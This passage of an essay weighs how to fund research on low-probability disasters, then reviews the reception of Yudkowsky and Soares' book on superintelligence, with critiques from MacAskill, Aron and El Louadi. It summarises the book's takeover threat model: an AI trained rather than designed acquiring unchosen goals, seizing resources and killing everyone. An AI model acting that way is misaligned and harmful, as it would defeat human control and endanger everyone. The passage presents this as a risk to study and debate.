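| Robots, with a danger of 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $10 |

The government should fund the first three. To match the power grid study, the robot study would need an expected benefit of $200 million, which would require the danger to have a probability of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000. Nordmann is right that scarcity matters, but here it only raises the standard for funding. If the estimated probability of the danger rose to 1 in 100, the robot study would go to the top of the list.

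The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes this as an example of the "nontrivial probability gambit", answering complaints about weak evidence by saying that the claim needs only a nontrivial probability. Yetter-Chappell's arithmetic is correct, but it isn't enough to decide which claims to fund when several have high expected stakes. The 1 percent estimate also needs to be justified if the evidence is weak.

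The quality of the arguments matters more when there are many claims. Suppose 1,000 people each predict a different $10 trillion disaster and ask for $10 million to study it. Ten of the dangers each have a 1 percent chance of being real, and the rest have none. Studying a real danger would prevent $100 billion of the damage. If officials choose at random, the average study has an expected benefit of $10 million, exactly what it costs. If experts first read all the arguments, approving eight of the ten serious claims and mistakenly approving about 50 of the others, the average approved study has an expected benefit of about $140 million. All the predicted disasters are equally large, so the whole improvement comes from checking the reasoning.

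### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems and hope they turn out well, rather than designing their goals. They say that a machine far more intelligent than people, if built with such methods, would end up with goals nobody had chosen, take the resources it needed to pursue them, and kill everyone in the process. One of their analogies is with evolution: humans were selected for spreading their genes, yet they invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of such machines.

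The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, found the book disappointing. He thought it relied too heavily on the analogy with evolution and took for granted a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He also thought it confused misaligned machines, whose goals differ from ours in some way, with catastrophically misaligned ones, and he disliked its proposed remedy. But he still considers an AI takeover a serious danger and wants people to work on reducing it.

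If AI improves gradually, engineers can find and correct many faults in weaker systems before they build stronger ones, which makes disaster less certain. Disaster is still possible, because they might miss a fault or be in too much of a hurry to fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares need near-certainty to support their title and something close to it to support a worldwide halt, but a much lower probability of disaster would justify a research programme.

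Others dismissed both the argument and the danger. Jacob Aron, reviewing the book for *New Scientist*, called its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. He thought people should leave superintelligence to science fiction and work on real problems.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, gives more reasons for the same conclusion. He says that in the sixty years since I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, nobody has observed a machine that keeps improving itself without human help. He adds that human researchers made the important advances of 2023 to 2025, and that progress followed smooth curves with no sudden acceleration. He regards the fear of extinction mainly as an ideological distraction from unemployment, surveillance and the power of a few companies.

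Like Bringsjord's fifty years, the sixty years are weak evidence because Yudkowsky and Soares expect the disaster only after somebody builds a superintelligence. Smooth progress is some evidence against a sudden jump, but it can still reach a dangerous level.

One of El Louadi's figures is misleading. He reports that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test with questions from many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit, however much the models improved.

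El Louadi calls the diversion of money and political attention "observable", but he doesn't measure it, and the survey experiments found no such effect on the public's worries. He also puts the chance of making progress against a misaligned superintelligence at close to zero. If he is right, that is a better reason to spend the money elsewhere than the lack of past disasters, because studying a threat is useless if no response could work. But he also says that ordinary techniques have reduced catastrophic failures in existing systems by orders of magnitude, which suggests that research on preventing such failures can succeed, at least while the systems are weaker than we are.
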